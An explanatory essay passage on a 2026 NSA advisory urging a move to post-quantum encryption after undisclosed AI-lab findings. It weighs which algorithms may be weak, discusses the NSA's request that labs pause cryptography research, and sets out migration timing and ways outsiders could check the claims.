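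The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out the secret from the advisory's wording. The NSA tells operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The list therefore includes the 256-bit curves that protect most web connections that lack post-quantum encryption. RSA is not on the list, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap where new signatures are not yet possible. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

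Such a stopgap could make sense even if the same attack worked on every curve. The best published general attack on an *n*-bit curve takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for 256 bits and 2¹⁹² for 384. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method took only 2^(*n*/4). A well-funded attacker could manage the 2⁶⁴ steps needed for the 256-bit curve, but the 384-bit curve would take 2⁹⁶, about four billion times as many.

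Hurst read the same list and was less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency might well have printed the same choices without any new attack. The sentence Valsorda quotes supports Hurst, because in it the NSA introduces the list as algorithms its existing suites do not approve. Matishak and Martin also note that none of the listed algorithms were approved for National Security Systems before the warning.

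Valsorda's better clue is the NSA's change of position on hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. According to Valsorda, the NSA used to recommend against hybrids. It now gives instructions for configuring them. The change suggests that the agency is in a hurry, but it doesn't show which algorithm is weak.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not share all the details. He advised assuming that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to the reactions collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). This advice is sensible for someone planning a full replacement, but it does not settle whether RSA is a safe stopgap.

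Other cryptographers had less information. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to change algorithms quickly. Cryptocurrencies, whose owners often authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

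### The papers on the replacement standards

Anthropic's Monday announcement made all this harder to follow. Within three days, the public heard that AI had found a new attack on the mathematics of the replacement standards, and that everyone should move to those standards immediately. Some reporters connected the two, including Otto, who wrote that the NSA's push came after Anthropic's disclosures.

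The attack in Monday's result needs a quantum computer and beats existing methods only for keys much larger than those in use, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*. At today's key sizes, it is considerably slower than attacks that are already impractical. Before publishing the work, Anthropic showed it to the government and to outside specialists in the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the group agreed the result leaves current online security intact. Anthropic still recommends both standards, though it is somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run.

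Whitehouse said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as these papers, and the joint statement of 5 December confirmed that it was unrelated to them.

Valsorda drew some comfort from the papers because they showed that the laboratories were attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that their best result was harmless. That reasoning holds only if a laboratory would publish its best result, and two days later the public learned that laboratories had been keeping other results secret. Believing that NIST's standards are unaffected therefore depends largely on trusting the companies. Their plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 makes the assurance more believable, since they would be the first to suffer if the standards were weak.

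### The request to stop looking

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article of 3 December. The article cited people familiar with the matter, who said that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop work on cryptography and confine any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

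According to VandeHei's unsourced article of 6 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the NSA and NIST's AI centre since the summer. The companies said they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

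If this is right, it helps to reconcile the official texts. An attack that needs enormous computing power would be a significant threat to military secrets but not to most bank accounts. Whitehouse expected it to remain "the domain of national security". The hypothetical missile-parts company would still have reason to worry, because its main concern is a foreign intelligence service.

The benefit of a pause is that nobody can steal a method that hasn't been worked out. But OpenAI and Anthropic pointed out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a foreign lab may find the same weaknesses while the American ones hold back. A pause that covered all cryptography would also stop American labs from testing the replacement standards just as the world comes to depend on them.

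The NSA's conflict of interest between attack and defence arises here too. Foreign governments use much of the same encryption, and a small team that coordinates with the agency would give it early knowledge of any weakness. But the NSA then told the public to change algorithms, which makes the communications of every foreign target that follows the advice harder to read. By VandeHei's account, it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the discovery would have had good reason to stay quiet for longer.

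### What the missing facts would change

Dalton observed that the measures stay the same no matter how much urgency the disclosures add. This gives some reason to doubt that secret knowledge changes what a defender should do, since NIST's public standards had supplied the remedy two years earlier. Urgency still matters to anyone with a limited budget.

Suppose the missile-parts company needs its designs to stay secret for 10 years and will take 3 years to change its encryption. The last design it sends under the old encryption must then stay secret for 13 years from now. If a foreign service can first break that encryption in 15 years, its recordings will be worthless. If it can do so in 8 years, it will read that last design 5 years too early. Finishing the change in 1 year would cut those 5 years to 3, but would make no difference if the encryption holds for 15 years. The company can estimate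 how long its secrets matter and how long the change will take, but the laboratories and agencies are better placed to estimate when the attack will become practical, and they have not published a date.

Naming the weak algorithm would also help, at least for a while. A company whose equipment cannot yet use ML-DSA could move its certificates from a 256-bit curve to RSA this month. That work is worth doing if only small curves are weak, but if RSA is equally weak, the company would do better to save its money for the move to ML-DSA. The NSA accepts RSA as a stopgap, which suggests that it knows of no practical attack on RSA, but the agency has not confirmed this.

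There is a reasonable case for withholding the algorithm's name. If it were published, researchers with a powerful model would know where to direct the model and that the search was likely to succeed. They already know from the warning that there is something to find. The name would narrow the search, though a foreign laboratory would hardly have overlooked elliptic curves after Valsorda's post.

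### What a sceptic could check

The replacement algorithms are open to inspection, though someone who remembers Dual EC might distrust any NSA request to switch to a different kind of encryption for secret reasons. Outside researchers designed the algorithms, competitors spent years attacking them, and NIST has published the full specifications.

Someone who doubts the NSA's warning can also use the hybrid method for key exchange, which exposes messages only if both the elliptic curve and ML-KEM fail. ML-KEM protects the traffic if the warning is right about the curve, and the curve would still protect it if the warning were groundless and ML-KEM had a hidden flaw. The user therefore gets most of the benefit of the advice without having to decide whether to believe the warning.

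Outsiders can monitor the change's progress because a computer that connects to a public server can detect which kinds of key exchange the server accepts. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. In mid-2027, anyone will be able to test whether OpenAI and Anthropic have made the promised change on their public websites, but outsiders will not be able to check the companies' internal systems.

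The discovery itself is much harder to confirm. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is better evidence than one company's word, but the public does not know whether they found the same ones. The NCSC heard about the discovery from the Americans, and when asked who had made it, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA. A company that sells AI also benefits from a reputation for models this capable. But the statements commit both companies to expensive changes to their own systems, and the companies would look foolish if the weaknesses turned out not to exist.

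The laboratories could offer some proof without publishing a method. If the attack lets them solve small versions of the elliptic-curve problem unusually fast, they could publish the answers to a few public challenges. Anybody could check an answer by multiplication, though the choice of challenge would reveal which algorithm was weak. They could instead publish a hash of a paper describing the method. The hash would disclose nothing now, but if the paper ever came out, readers could use the hash to confirm that the paper existed by December 2026.

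It is unclear when the techniques might become public. Prince wrote that researchers had given the industry time to act before that happened, which suggests a delay, but the laboratories have not promised to publish at all. They could safely explain an ordinary software flaw once users had installed the repair. Publishing these techniques would still help anyone who had kept recordings of old traffic, so the laboratories would have a reason to keep them secret for as long as the recorded messages mattered.
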